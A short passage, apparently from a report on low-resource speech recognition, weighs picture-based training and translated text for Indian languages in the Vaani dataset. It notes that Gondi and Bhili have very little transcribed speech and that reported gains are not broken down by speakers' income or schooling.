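No one has compared two of these methods on the same budget, and their gains are reported in different measures, so the table can't be used to rank them. It does suggest which to try first. Training on pictures is the best value where recordings already exist, because it needs no new recordings and the experiment had strong controls. Translated text is a cheap addition for large scheduled languages. For Gondi and Bhili, neither method can replace field recording and transcription, since Vaani has less than half an hour of transcribed speech in the two languages combined.

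None of the measured gains is broken down by income or schooling. Vaani's coordinators recorded both for its speakers, about a quarter of whom placed themselves in the two lowest of six social classes. The project does not list either among the details it releases with each recording. Publishing error rates for these groups could show whether picture training helps poorer speakers as much as richer ones.
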